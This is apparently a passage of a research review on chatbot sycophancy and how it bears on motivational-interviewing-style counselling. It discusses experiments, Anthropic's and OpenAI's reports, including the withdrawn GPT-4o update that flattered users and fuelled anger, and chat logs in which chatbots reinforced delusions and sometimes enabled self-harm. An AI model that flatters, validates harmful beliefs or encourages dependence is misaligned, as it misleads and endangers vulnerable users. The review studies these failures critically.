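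Another experiment tested longer use by randomly assigning 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Afterwards, the sycophantic group was less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70). Their preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot was also 0.37 of a point weaker, though they spent no less time with other people.

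People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, though they felt more certain than people whose chatbot challenged them. They were also no less intellectually humble. In a further study of 1,099 people, those who discussed a conflict in one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot didn't blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used a neutral one.

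These results suggest that disapproval accounts for a good part of the differences in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. They don't prove it, because the two teams measured different things and people may well have taken the neutral replies as agreement. It seems reasonable to conclude that a chatbot that takes the user's side leaves them surer of themselves than one that objects, but little or no surer than an impartial one.

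### How much validation people want

Cheng and colleagues found that people trust a chatbot more when it sides with them. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, reported that trust falls when a chatbot goes too far. They sorted replies to people in a conflict into five levels:

1. Critical replies question the user's view.
2. Neutral replies neither support nor oppose it.
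3. Affirmative replies validate the user to a limited extent.
4. Sycophantic replies praise the user and take their side.
5. Hyper-sycophantic replies glorify the user's view.

An affirmative reply to the man who plans to miss Christmas might be, "It makes sense that you don't feel like going." A hyper-sycophantic one might be, "What incredible strength it takes to walk away from someone like that!"

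Yu and Rau showed written scenarios and chatbot replies to 1,003 people, about half of whom read about conflicts at work and half about personal ones. People trusted the chatbot most and thought it most competent when its replies were neutral or affirmative, and less so when they were critical or sycophantic. Warmth ratings also mostly peaked with affirmative replies, but in personal conflicts they rose again for the most sycophantic ones.

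Both sets of results can be right. Cheng and colleagues compared only approval with disapproval, so they couldn't have detected a preference for something in between. Yu and Rau's participants also had a better chance of noticing flattery. Unlike someone talking to a chatbot about a real quarrel, they read a series of replies at different levels and answered six questions about sycophancy for each one, such as whether the chatbot was siding with them just to please them.

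Written scenarios can't show what repeated praise does to people, and Yu and Rau measured opinions of the chatbot rather than judgement or behaviour. They also raised agreement and flattery together, so it's unclear which one people disliked. Still, the results suggest that a counselling chatbot could hold back praise and agreement without seeming cold.

Yu and Rau also had ten recent models reply to 20 real conflicts and then rate the replies for sycophancy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, while GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 scored highest, at just over 4.3 out of 7. Replies to personal conflicts were more sycophantic than replies to work conflicts, which is worrying for counselling.

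### People who say it helped

Many people value a chatbot's affirmation and resent attempts to remove it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit community about ChatGPT. A rough count based on word lists found that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 9.5% was negative.

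Some people wrote that validation had helped them recognise abuse, get through a mental health crisis or calm an autistic meltdown, and a few said it had saved their lives. Others blamed it for feeding their anxiety or giving them false confidence in a project they later abandoned.

One commenter, who claimed to be a mental health practitioner, had supported people with severe depression and trauma. The commenter regarded it as healing when GPT-4o told people that seeking support had taken courage, or that getting this far was already remarkable, and thought such replies went beyond telling people they were wonderful. Another user cited the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, who considered "unconditional positive regard" essential to therapy.

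This defence is stronger than it may look, because the practitioner's examples aren't clear cases of sycophancy. Telling someone that it took courage to ask for help acknowledges a specific effort, as an MI affirmation should, without endorsing their account of a quarrel or their plans. Houck and colleagues also distinguish acceptance from agreement: a therapist can have positive regard for a client without approving of everything the client does. A chatbot could stop endorsing users' interpretations and actions and still provide much of what these users valued.

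Someone who has spent years being told that a partner's violence is their own fault may need to hear that their interpretation is correct and that leaving is reasonable. On Cheng and colleagues' scales, this person would count as harmed, because they would be more convinced of being right and less willing to repair the relationship. The scales suit the everyday disputes for which the researchers designed them. To limit distress, the researchers chose conflicts with fairly low stakes, so their results provide little evidence about people in abusive relationships or in crisis.

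Ibrahim and colleagues' results support part of what these users report, namely that talking to the chatbot brings relief, at least in the moment. Among 391 people who discussed a personal problem, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated it higher than those who used the neutral one, by 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for recognising their worth and strengths. Over the three weeks, people consistently felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot.

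After three weeks, the sycophantic chatbot had done no more for people's emotional well-being than the neutral or challenging ones, and it hadn't made them feel better understood by other people. Its effects were no larger for people with weak social ties, so there was no sign that lonely users were especially at risk. But the participants were members of the general public, and the same replies might help or harm a severely depressed person more. A chatbot can also reinforce some users' delusions by agreeing with them.

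The Reddit posts can't settle this either. People choose whether to post, nobody verified what they wrote or the practitioner's credentials, and the people a chatbot harmed most may be the least likely to write about it. The posts are good evidence that some people find affirmation valuable, but weak evidence of how often it helps.

### From quarrels to counselling

None of these experiments tested a chatbot designed to elicit users' own reasons for change, so none compared eliciting with praising or explaining. They measured conviction, trust, satisfaction and willingness to make amends. The closest measure to change talk was one of the three statements behind Cheng and colleagues' repair score, "I should change certain aspects of myself so that this would not happen again". Participants rated their agreement with it, but nobody asked them why they might want to change.

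A direct test would have the same model affirm some ambivalent people and ask others for their own reasons to change. Researchers would count the change talk in each group and check weeks later whether anyone had changed. I have found no such study, though one may exist.

Zeng and Nakano paid 192 people to discuss their diet, or anything else they wanted to change, with GPT-4o in one of several set-ups. One set-up gave GPT-4o sample motivational interviewing (MI) dialogues to imitate, but the model mostly gave advice, and only 6% of its sentences were questions. Their own system tracked the client's goals and problems and chose a strategy before each reply, and 45% of its sentences were questions. The system in the middle column followed rules that a program had extracted from MI sessions.

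| | Mostly advising | Rule-based | Mostly questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change talk per session, diet | 1.96 | 2.42 | 3.96 |
| Change talk per session, any topic | 3.88 | 1.96 | 3.88 |
| Share of change talk prompted by advice, diet | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| Share of change talk prompted by advice, any topic | 83% | 45% | 1% |

The questioning system drew out twice as much change talk about diet as the advising one, but exactly the same amount when people chose their own topic. Most of the change talk with the advising system, however, was a response to its suggestions. Without those responses, people made about half a change-talk remark per session with the advising system and nearly four with the questioning one. This fits the idea that advice gets people to agree with a plan while questions get them to offer their own reasons. But there were only 24 people for each combination of system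 and topic, and Zeng and Nakano don't report whether chance could explain the differences in change talk.

People felt most motivated after talking to the advising system. Zeng and Nakano interpret this as overreliance on AI, but the advice may have been useful. Each person had only one session, with no follow-up, so the study can't show which system led to more change. The researchers also didn't vary praise.

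Two other studies did measure later behaviour. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of a GPT-4o exercise coach with inactive adults over six weeks. One version was told not to be empathetic, the second showed the model's ordinary empathy, and the third followed a method based on how health professionals respond to patients. People's intention to follow the advice and their confidence that they could rose slightly faster with the third version than with the first. Average daily steps ranged from 4,741 with the unempathetic coach to 5,217 with the ordinary one, and the differences could easily be due to chance. The analysis included only 13 of the 33 people who started, which is far too few to rule out a useful effect. The study also varied empathy, which is different from praising clients or eliciting their own reasons for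 change.

*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes an attempt to use chatbots to change the behaviour of people who had posted toxic comments online. Many were willing to talk in good faith, and a sizeable minority reflected on their behaviour or expressed a willingness to change. But participants later behaved no differently from a control group, and those who had reflective conversations improved no more than those who had hostile ones. Posting abuse differs from smoking or drinking, and most of these people hadn't asked for help. Even so, the result suggests that a chatbot could elicit change talk without changing what people do.

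## What has been found in assistants already in public use?

In the experiments on users' judgement, researchers told the chatbots whether to flatter people or challenge them. Records of ordinary use can show how often commercial chatbots flatter people without being told to. The companies that sell the chatbots hold the fullest records, so outside researchers mostly depend on conversations and recollections that users volunteer. Nearly all of this evidence concerns agreement and praise, and very little shows whether these products draw out people's own reasons for change.

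### Asking Claude what to do

The broadest study is Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and colleagues. They took a random sample of a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and reduced it to about 639,000 by filtering for unique users. A language model then picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives (e.g. "Should I...?"), excluding requests for facts. Health made up 27% of these conversations, work 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

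Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged each conversation for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly. It found Claude sycophantic in 9% of all conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. People asked about relationships far more often than about spirituality, so relationships accounted for the largest share of the sycophantic conversations, roughly a third.

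One common fault was that Claude agreed the other person was in the wrong when it had only the user's account. Another was that it helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. In both cases Claude affirmed an interpretation of an absent person, which is riskier than affirming a feeling.

Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic treats pushback as one reason for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. But if an extra 6% of conversations contain pushback, and pushback adds 9 points to the rate, the overall rate rises by only about half a point, while the rate in relationship conversations was 16 points above the average. Pushback may have a stronger effect in conversations about relationships,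 but most of the gap probably has another cause, such as users' one-sided stories.

A reply can also be frank without eliciting the client's own reasons. Suppose a woman asks whether to leave her job, and Claude tells her bluntly that her savings won't last and lists ten things to do first. The reply would probably count as non-sycophantic. MI coders wouldn't object to the advice, because she asked for it, but they wouldn't credit Claude with drawing out her own reasons. The 91% of conversations without sycophancy could therefore contain any amount of explaining.

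Shen and colleagues used their results to train later models. They identified ways people push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and based artificial relationship scenarios on them. The model in training wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded the replies against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

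To test the new models, the team used real conversations that users had shared through a feedback button and in which older models had been sycophantic. Each new model read the earlier replies as its own and continued the conversation. This bad example made it harder to change direction, whereas in Jha and colleagues' test each model continued a competent psychiatrist's session. Even so, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships only half as often as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 and another new model, Mythos Preview, also improved across guidance as a whole.

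The improvement may be smaller in ordinary use, because the team chose conversations that had exposed the older models' weaknesses. A new model with different weaknesses would look better on this test even if it were no better overall. Anthropic also changed many other things between the models and doesn't claim to know how much the new training data contributed.

One example does resemble good counselling. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A counsellor could have made the same observation and then asked what the user thought of it.

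### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has published less about how people use ChatGPT for guidance, but it has explained one failure in unusual detail. On Thursday 24 April 2025, it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. By Sunday, staff could see the model was behaving badly, and they changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

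OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version's replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), said that as well as flattering people, the update validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

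An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 7 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 6.8 to 6.3. Raising their weight to 30% puts the flattering reply ahead, 6.9 to 6.4.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, mostly because of its tone and style. The release process had no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh these vague misgivings against good scores. It decided to release the update, and later called that the wrong decision.

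This account supports the idea that people's ratings can teach a model to please them, and Anderson and colleagues' argument that immediate ratings reward the wrong replies, since OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about short-term feedback. But this was the company's early assessment, made within a week. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so the relative importance of each change is unknown.

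The evidence on commercial motives is more ambiguous. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users record usage patterns as well as ratings, so a version that people used more could have had an advantage. But OpenAI doesn't cite higher usage as a reason for releasing this update. It also withdrew the update within days, which suggests that popularity in a trial wasn't enough to keep it in use once the problem was obvious.

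OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) listed life advice and coaching among those uses.

### OpenAI's policy on personal decisions

Three months after the withdrawal, OpenAI set out a policy that comes closer to eliciting the person's own reasons. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) promised new behaviour for important personal decisions. If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and help the person weigh the pros and cons rather than give an answer.

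Asking about both sides suits this example, because a counsellor has no reason to favour either staying or leaving. It is less suitable for a drinker who wants to cut down, because asking about the advantages of drinking invites sustain talk. The policy also goes further than MI by withholding an answer from someone who has asked for one.

The August post contains no measurements of whether ChatGPT follows the policy. Three days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on its new models, included measurements of sycophancy. On a fixed set of messages resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's faster model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In an early trial with real users, the faster model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

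These are large reductions, and the figures from real use are particularly valuable. However, OpenAI also used sycophancy scores as a reward during training. If a similar scoring method produced the final results, GPT-5 may partly have learned to score well on it. The section on sycophancy doesn't list the behaviours that raise the score, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers excessive praise as well as agreement.

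OpenAI's later measurements focus on people in distress. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports working with more than 170 mental health experts and reducing replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Its document on the August 2026 updates to GPT-5.6 lists mental health tests with simulated users. Such tests may make ChatGPT safer in a crisis, but a good result wouldn't show that it helps someone think through an ordinary decision.

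A chatbot can also fail to listen without flattering the user, and sycophancy scores could miss this. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn’t fully fixed its most concerning problem* describes a test by Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. Her team told GPT-5 that they felt overwhelmed and needed it to listen, and it replied with 710 words of advice, more than the average therapist in Scholich and colleagues' study wrote across both scripts. One reply from a test doesn't show how often this happens to real users.

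### When is a summary sycophantic?

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines far more extreme conversations and shows how hard it can be to distinguish sycophancy from good listening. It draws on the chat logs of 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had encouraged or accompanied delusions. Some believed they had found a way to travel faster than light, and others believed the chatbot was conscious. One died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

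A language model from Google labelled the 391,562 messages in the logs using 28 codes, six of which covered sycophancy. One of the six, "reflective summary", applied to 36.3% of the chatbots' messages. Moore and colleagues call it the most common sign of sycophancy, although they also report that 37.5% of messages attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas.

The "reflective summary" code covers messages that restate what the user said to show understanding, with openings such as "It sounds like...". It excludes summaries the user asked for and interpretations that add substantial new content. This makes it close to MI's definition of a simple reflection, which is a basic skill for MI counsellors. A counsellor who made no such reflections in a whole session would score badly.

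The two uses of a summary differ in how they treat the client's claim. A counsellor presents it as the client's own view, so that the client can hear it, correct it and think further. The counsellor also chooses what to include and often follows the summary with a question, as the partner does in Miller and Rollnick's workshop exercise.

The chatbots in the logs often restated a user's idea, extended it, and then told the user that they were exceptional and the idea was important. When one user described a magnetic energy system, the chatbot replied that they had "essentially outlined a system" that stores energy in a stable plasma arc. By summarizing the idea this way, the chatbot implied that the system would work.

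In an invented case, a man says, "I've found a way to get free power from the Earth's magnetic field, but my brother says I need to sleep." A sycophantic summary would be, "You've solved a problem that physicists have missed, and your brother can't see it yet." A counsellor might say, "This idea excites you, and your brother is worried about how little you're sleeping. What do you think about the sleep?" Both replies repeat what he said, but the second leaves open whether his discovery is real and lets him voice a concern about his own health.

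The coding couldn't capture this difference well because the labelling model received the three messages before each message but not the ones that followed. It therefore couldn't account for whether the user corrected the summary or what the chatbot did next. The 36.3% figure may include both good and bad reflections, and a developer who tried to reduce it to zero would remove both.

Reflection still has risks when someone is losing touch with reality. A chatbot that keeps restating a delusion in neutral words may strengthen it by treating it as an ordinary topic. The psychologists in Iftikhar and colleagues' study were similarly worried by one of GPT-4's replies. Motivational interviewing offers limited guidance here, because a person with a fixed false belief may have no mixed feelings to resolve.

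Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, some through a support group, and left out logs with no sign of delusions, so their percentages don't describe ordinary users. They had no comparison group, so the study can't show whether chatbots summarise more in delusional conversations than in others. Two of the 19 people account for nearly half of all the messages. In a check across all the codes, human raters confirmed only about two thirds of the matches the model had flagged, so some of the labels are wrong. The researchers say that their codes describe these conversations and can't identify delusional ones.

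The logs show that acknowledging feelings isn't enough in a crisis. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in about 66% of these cases, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56%. They encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

### What users value and complain about

People who use chatbots for support often know about these problems and continue anyway. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support at least once a week. Eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had first used a chatbot for work, study or planning and had gradually begun to discuss personal matters.

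Participants valued immediate replies, low cost and the absence of judgement. One, who had given up therapy partly because of its cost, said the chatbot "helped to dissect and pick my own brain", which sounds more like eliciting than advice. But participants also described becoming dependent on chatbots, and some felt that one-sided validation had distorted their view of events.

Vecchione and colleagues blame companies for designing chatbots to keep people engaged. Their interviews are good evidence that some users find it hard to stop, but users can't know why a company trained a model to behave as it does. In a post, OpenAI denies that it tries to hold people's attention and says that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign of success, but it also says that it tracks whether people come back each day, week or month. People might come back because a chatbot is useful or because it flatters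 them, and OpenAI couldn't tell which from the number of visits.

In a larger study focused on people with serious mental health problems, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) searched 33 Reddit communities for posts that mentioned both AI and severe distress. They analysed 230 of these posts and used them to design a survey. The 202 American adults who answered it had all used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year, and about half had had suicidal thoughts in that time.

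Some of the posts complain about habits that MI coders would also notice. One person wrote that the chatbot mostly repeated what they had told it, apparently to please them. Another received praise for managing to eat a slice of toast and found the praise empty. It might well count as an affirmation under the MITI's rules, because it names a specific effort. The example suggests that specific praise isn't enough unless the person also regards the effort as an achievement.

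In the survey, 81.2% of people had received generic or repetitive replies, and 64% of those said that a chatbot shouldn't respond that way. One complained that the chatbot repeated earlier answers instead of continuing where they had left off. Another felt worse when it forgot what they had told it. On Reddit, one person who had asked for help found it odd to be told to join a support group or seek therapy, and another said they already knew the information in a standard crisis message. These complaints fit Miller and Rollnick's point that lack of knowledge seldom holds people back.

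Excessive agreement was nearly as common, and 73.8% of respondents had experienced it. This is compatible with Anthropic's figure of 9%, because the survey counted people who had encountered the problem even rarely over a year, while Anthropic counted conversations. If each conversation had an independent 9% chance of being sycophantic, someone who had 14 conversations would have a 73% chance of encountering sycophancy at least once. The survey also covered every brand of chatbot and relied on people's own idea of excessive agreement.

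People who reported more sycophancy also reported more bad outcomes (a correlation of 0.39), as did people who reported more generic replies (0.37). People whose chatbots had helped them organise their thoughts reported more good outcomes (0.35) and fewer bad ones (−0.33). Of the behaviours in these results, helping someone organise their thoughts is probably the closest to eliciting the person's own reasons for change. But warmth had almost the same correlation with good outcomes (0.36), and people in a better state may have remembered their conversations more favourably.

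Varadarajan and colleagues also asked people how important they considered seven qualities in a chatbot that offers emotional support.

| Quality | Average importance, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Honesty about uncertainty and limitations | 4.46 |
| Openness about the limits of privacy | 4.34 |
| Practical guidance | 4.31 |
| Respectful pushback | 4.21 |
| Detecting a crisis | 4.16 |
| Asking what kind of help the person wants | 4.07 |
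| Emotional warmth | 3.99 |

Warmth ranked last, but only by half a point, so these people wanted an honest chatbot that was also warm. Practical guidance ranked above being asked what kind of help they wanted. This is some of the best evidence that people in distress want advice, and that when they complain about generic replies, they are complaining about bad advice. The survey didn't include help in finding one's own reasons for change, so we don't know how people would rank it.

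Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to almost nine in ten participants, and nearly all of them approved of the suggestion. But people who received it more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional afterwards. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of a person contacting someone they trusted. These are only correlations, and people with supportive friends may have been more likely to mention them, prompting the chatbot to suggest talking to them.

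The reasons people gave for choosing a chatbot may explain why a referral often has so little effect. About 71% were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication. The most common reason, given by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person, while 31% said they couldn't afford professional help. If someone is avoiding their therapist for fear of being a burden, telling them to see a therapist doesn't address that fear, and a chatbot would have to ask about it first.

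Three quarters of the people in the survey found their conversations helpful often or very often, and only 3% found them harmful that often. People who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported similar benefits to those who hadn't, but they also reported more dependence and more replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced unfounded beliefs. High average satisfaction could therefore hide a problem among the users most at risk. Because the survey relied on memory and a single questionnaire, it can't establish whether the chatbots made anyone worse.

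### Products built for mental health

Companies designed Ash, Wysa and Woebot specifically for emotional support or therapy. The published research on them mostly covers things other than how well they draw out a user's own thoughts. Woebot's developers tested it in a randomised trial in which it taught young adults cognitive behavioural therapy, and Wysa combines conversation with structured exercises. Vecchione and colleagues describe early studies of such programs in which users had fewer symptoms of depression, trusted the program and felt a bond with it. Company employees ran several of these studies. Moore and colleagues cite a study of Ash, *Beyond Simulations* (2026), which uses 20,000 real conversations to examine safety.

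None of the three companies seems to have published a measure of how well its program elicits people's own reasons for change, such as the amount of change talk per session or MITI scores. Fewer symptoms and a stronger bond are worthwhile results, but a program could achieve them by teaching and encouraging people, which may be entirely appropriate for cognitive behavioural therapy. A buyer who wants a program to help ambivalent people find their own reasons for change therefore has little evidence on which to choose one.

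Dedicated products may also reach only a small share of the people who seek this kind of help. Vecchione and colleagues invited users of both dedicated and general-purpose chatbots to take part in their study, and all 18 participants used general-purpose ones.

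## Do unasked-for advice and praise undermine a client's autonomy?

The objection to unasked-for advice and praise is that they may weaken a client's autonomy, even when the advice is sound and the praise is sincere. Yet many users enjoy a chatbot's praise, and people in distress say they want practical guidance.

### What autonomy means

Researchers on motivational interviewing (MI) often borrow their account of autonomy from self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed. In *Self-Determination Theory* (2022), Ryan and Deci define acting autonomously as acting with a full sense of volition, endorsement and choice. *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) defines the opposite as behaviour that a person regulates without endorsing it. A woman who stops smoking because she cares about her lungs is acting autonomously, but a woman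 who stops only to end her husband's nagging is not.

People can also pressure themselves. Ryan and Deci rank motives from least to most autonomous, and the table pairs each with an invented remark by a drinker.

| Motive | Why the person acts | What a drinker might say |
|---|---|---|
| External | To gain a reward or avoid a punishment | "I have to cut down or my wife will leave." |
| Introjected | To avoid guilt or win approval | "I need to cut down. I'd be ashamed to tell you I hadn't." |
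| Identified | Because the result matters to them | "I want to be alert when I put my son to bed." |
| Integrated | Because it also fits their other values | "Drinking less goes with the kind of father I try to be." |

Ryan and Deci put intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is enjoyable, in a class of its own.

If the goal is to drink less, all four remarks are change talk, so a high count of change talk doesn't show that clients have found reasons they endorse. For this reason, *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* argues for distinguishing between types of change talk.

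Autonomy is also different from independence, which Deci and Ryan (2012) treat as a separate dimension in *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing*. A patient who trusts her doctor and chooses to follow his advice is still autonomous, although she depends on him. A man who drinks alone, hates it and tells nobody has little autonomy, even though he is independent.

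### The argument in steps

The case against unasked-for advice and praise has three steps.

1. Someone who is still deciding needs to work out what matters to them. If advice comes before any questions, they respond to the adviser's reasons instead of finding their own.
2. If a counsellor praises every move towards change, winning more praise becomes a reason to make the next one. In Ryan and Deci's terms, the motive is introjected.
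3. A person who has relied on someone else's reasons and approval has had little practice in deciding. They will be less able to make the next decision and more likely to go back for advice.

Long before chatbots existed, Thomas Gordon included both advice and praise in his list of twelve roadblocks: ordering, warning, moralising, advising, arguing, criticising, praising or agreeing, ridiculing, analysing, reassuring or sympathising, questioning, and changing the subject. In *Warning*, an excerpt from his book for leaders, he argues that all twelve express a wish to change the person rather than accept them. He also argues that, to varying degrees, they take responsibility for a problem away from the person who has it.

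Gordon's *What Are the Roadblocks to Helping Your Child?*, a version for parents, lists the harm each roadblock can do. Advice can imply that the child can't solve the problem, and it cuts short their own thinking about alternatives. Praise can seem patronising or manipulative, and it can make a child anxious if it doesn't match how they see themselves. "Don't worry" can suggest that it isn't all right to feel bad. The UNC School of Medicine (2025) gives a similar reason for avoiding roadblocks with clients, which is that they can distract people from exploring their own thoughts.

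Gordon supports his list with examples rather than experiments. Taken literally, the list would also rule out much of MI, because it includes questions such as "What have you done to try to solve it?" and interpretation, of which complex reflection is a kind. Gordon says many of these responses are harmless unless the person has a problem or strong feelings, but people who seek counselling usually have one or the other.

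### Does unasked-for advice backfire?

In the 1960s the psychologist Jack Brehm coined the term "reactance" for the urge to regain a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. In his example, Mr Smith often chooses to play golf on Sundays. One Sunday Mrs Smith tells him he must play because she wants him out of the house, and golf now appeals to him much less than pottering in his workshop. If Brehm was right, a counsellor could put a client off a change by insisting on it, even if the client was already inclined to make it.

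Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004), in *Reactance to Recommendations*, tested how people respond when an expert recommends or advises against something they probably like. In four experiments, 438 students compared granola bars or cars, including one found attractive in earlier testing, then read a recommendation before choosing. The table shows how many chose the attractive product after a specialist magazine recommended it or advised against it.

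| Experiment | Students | Magazine in favour | Magazine against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Granola bars | All | 71% | 93% |
| 2. Granola bars | Told they might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| 2. Granola bars | Told they might receive a random bar | 75% | 44% |
| 3. Granola bars | More prone to reactance | 53% | 79% |
| 3. Granola bars | Less prone to reactance | 63% | 36% |
| 4. Cars | More prone to reactance | 47% | 92% |
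| 4. Cars | Less prone to reactance | 53% | 52% |

When the choice was real, or when students had said in a questionnaire that they resented restrictions, the magazine's opposition made them more likely to choose the product. These students found the decision harder and less satisfying, but they were generally more confident that they had chosen well. Students who resented restrictions less followed the advice about granola bars but ignored the advice about cars. In the first experiment, some students read an ordinary shopper's opinion instead, which made no significant difference to their choices. So people may react more strongly to a chatbot if they regard it as an expert.

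A drinker who is told to cut down is in much the same position as a student whose favourite snack the magazine rejected. But nobody in these experiments had asked for a recommendation, so Fitzsimons and Lehmann couldn't compare requested advice with unrequested advice. The students may have resisted being contradicted rather than being advised. Choosing a snack also doesn't involve the ambivalence of giving up a habit.

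*The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* compares advice people asked for with advice they didn't, using a survey of people who had recently received advice and a study with imagined scenarios. People rated advice they hadn't asked for as less useful and were less likely to act on it. They also responded better when they wanted advice, which is different from having asked for it. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) found strong support, in an online experiment with 955 people, for the process that reactance theory predicts when people receive advice.

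Unasked-for advice therefore seems to meet more resistance, especially if it goes against what the person wants. This is a practical reason for a chatbot to ask questions first, but it doesn't show that advice replaces people's own reasoning. Someone who argues back hasn't adopted the adviser's reasons, though they aren't fully autonomous either. A student who picks a bar because a magazine warned against it is still letting the magazine influence the choice. The people most likely to stop reasoning for themselves are those who comply without protest, and none of these studies measured how much thinking those people did.

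### Does praise make people act for approval?

The best evidence on praise counts against the argument's second step. In *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies of how rewards affect people's interest in an activity. One measure was whether people continued the activity when they were free to do something else. Rewards for completing a task reduced this by 0.36 of a standard deviation, but positive feedback increased it by 0.33. At that size, the average person who received positive feedback would show more interest than about 63% of those who didn't.

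Ryan and Deci explain that people need to feel competent as well as autonomous, and that they learn from positive feedback that they are doing well. But the theory distinguishes informative praise from controlling praise, which pressures people to keep meeting someone else's expectations. For example, "You got through Friday at the pub on lemonade" is informative, while "I'm so pleased with you, don't let me down next week" is controlling because it gives the drinker somebody to please.

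Even the favourable result applies only loosely to counselling. The experiments measured intrinsic motivation, but few people cut down on drinking for enjoyment. A counsellor has to help clients reach identified or integrated motivation, which praise could affect differently.

In *The effects of praise on children's intrinsic motivation*, Henderlong and Lepper (2002) concluded that praise can strengthen motivation, weaken it or leave it unchanged. Sincere praise is most useful when it credits something the child can control, supports their autonomy, sets attainable standards and relies little on comparison with others. Corpus and Good (2020) returned to the question of whether praise helps and still called the answer "tremendously complex". According to Haimovitz and Corpus (2011), praise for effort and strategy makes learners more resilient and readier to take on challenges than praise for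 traits or ability does, though most of this research involved children.

These findings mostly support the MI rule that an affirmation should name something specific the client has done. They give less support to the "complex" affirmation, which names the quality behind the action. "You kept wine out of the house for ten days" credits a strategy the client can use again, whereas "You're a determined person" describes a trait and may be harder to live up to after a relapse. But adults praised for determination may not respond as children praised for cleverness do, so the findings are only a reason to test the two kinds of affirmation against each other.

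None of this research covers a chatbot that praises someone in every reply. Repetition alone could make praise controlling, since the user would notice when it stopped. One of the professionals who reviewed the GPT-4 chatbot for young adults had this worry, but no one has tested it.

### Are people less able to decide next time?

The evidence for the third step is weaker still. Gordon says that advice can cause dependency, but he doesn't say how often. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family after three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot. This suggests a change in whom they would turn to, not in how well they could decide.

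*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) includes "dependency induction" among seven harms a counselling chatbot can do, and describes it as excessive reassurance or emotional reliance that erodes the proper limits of the relationship. Most of the eight models tested produced it every time or nearly every time. However, the program playing the client was designed to provoke the harm, and could revise its approach up to five times if it failed. The result shows that models can encourage dependence, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

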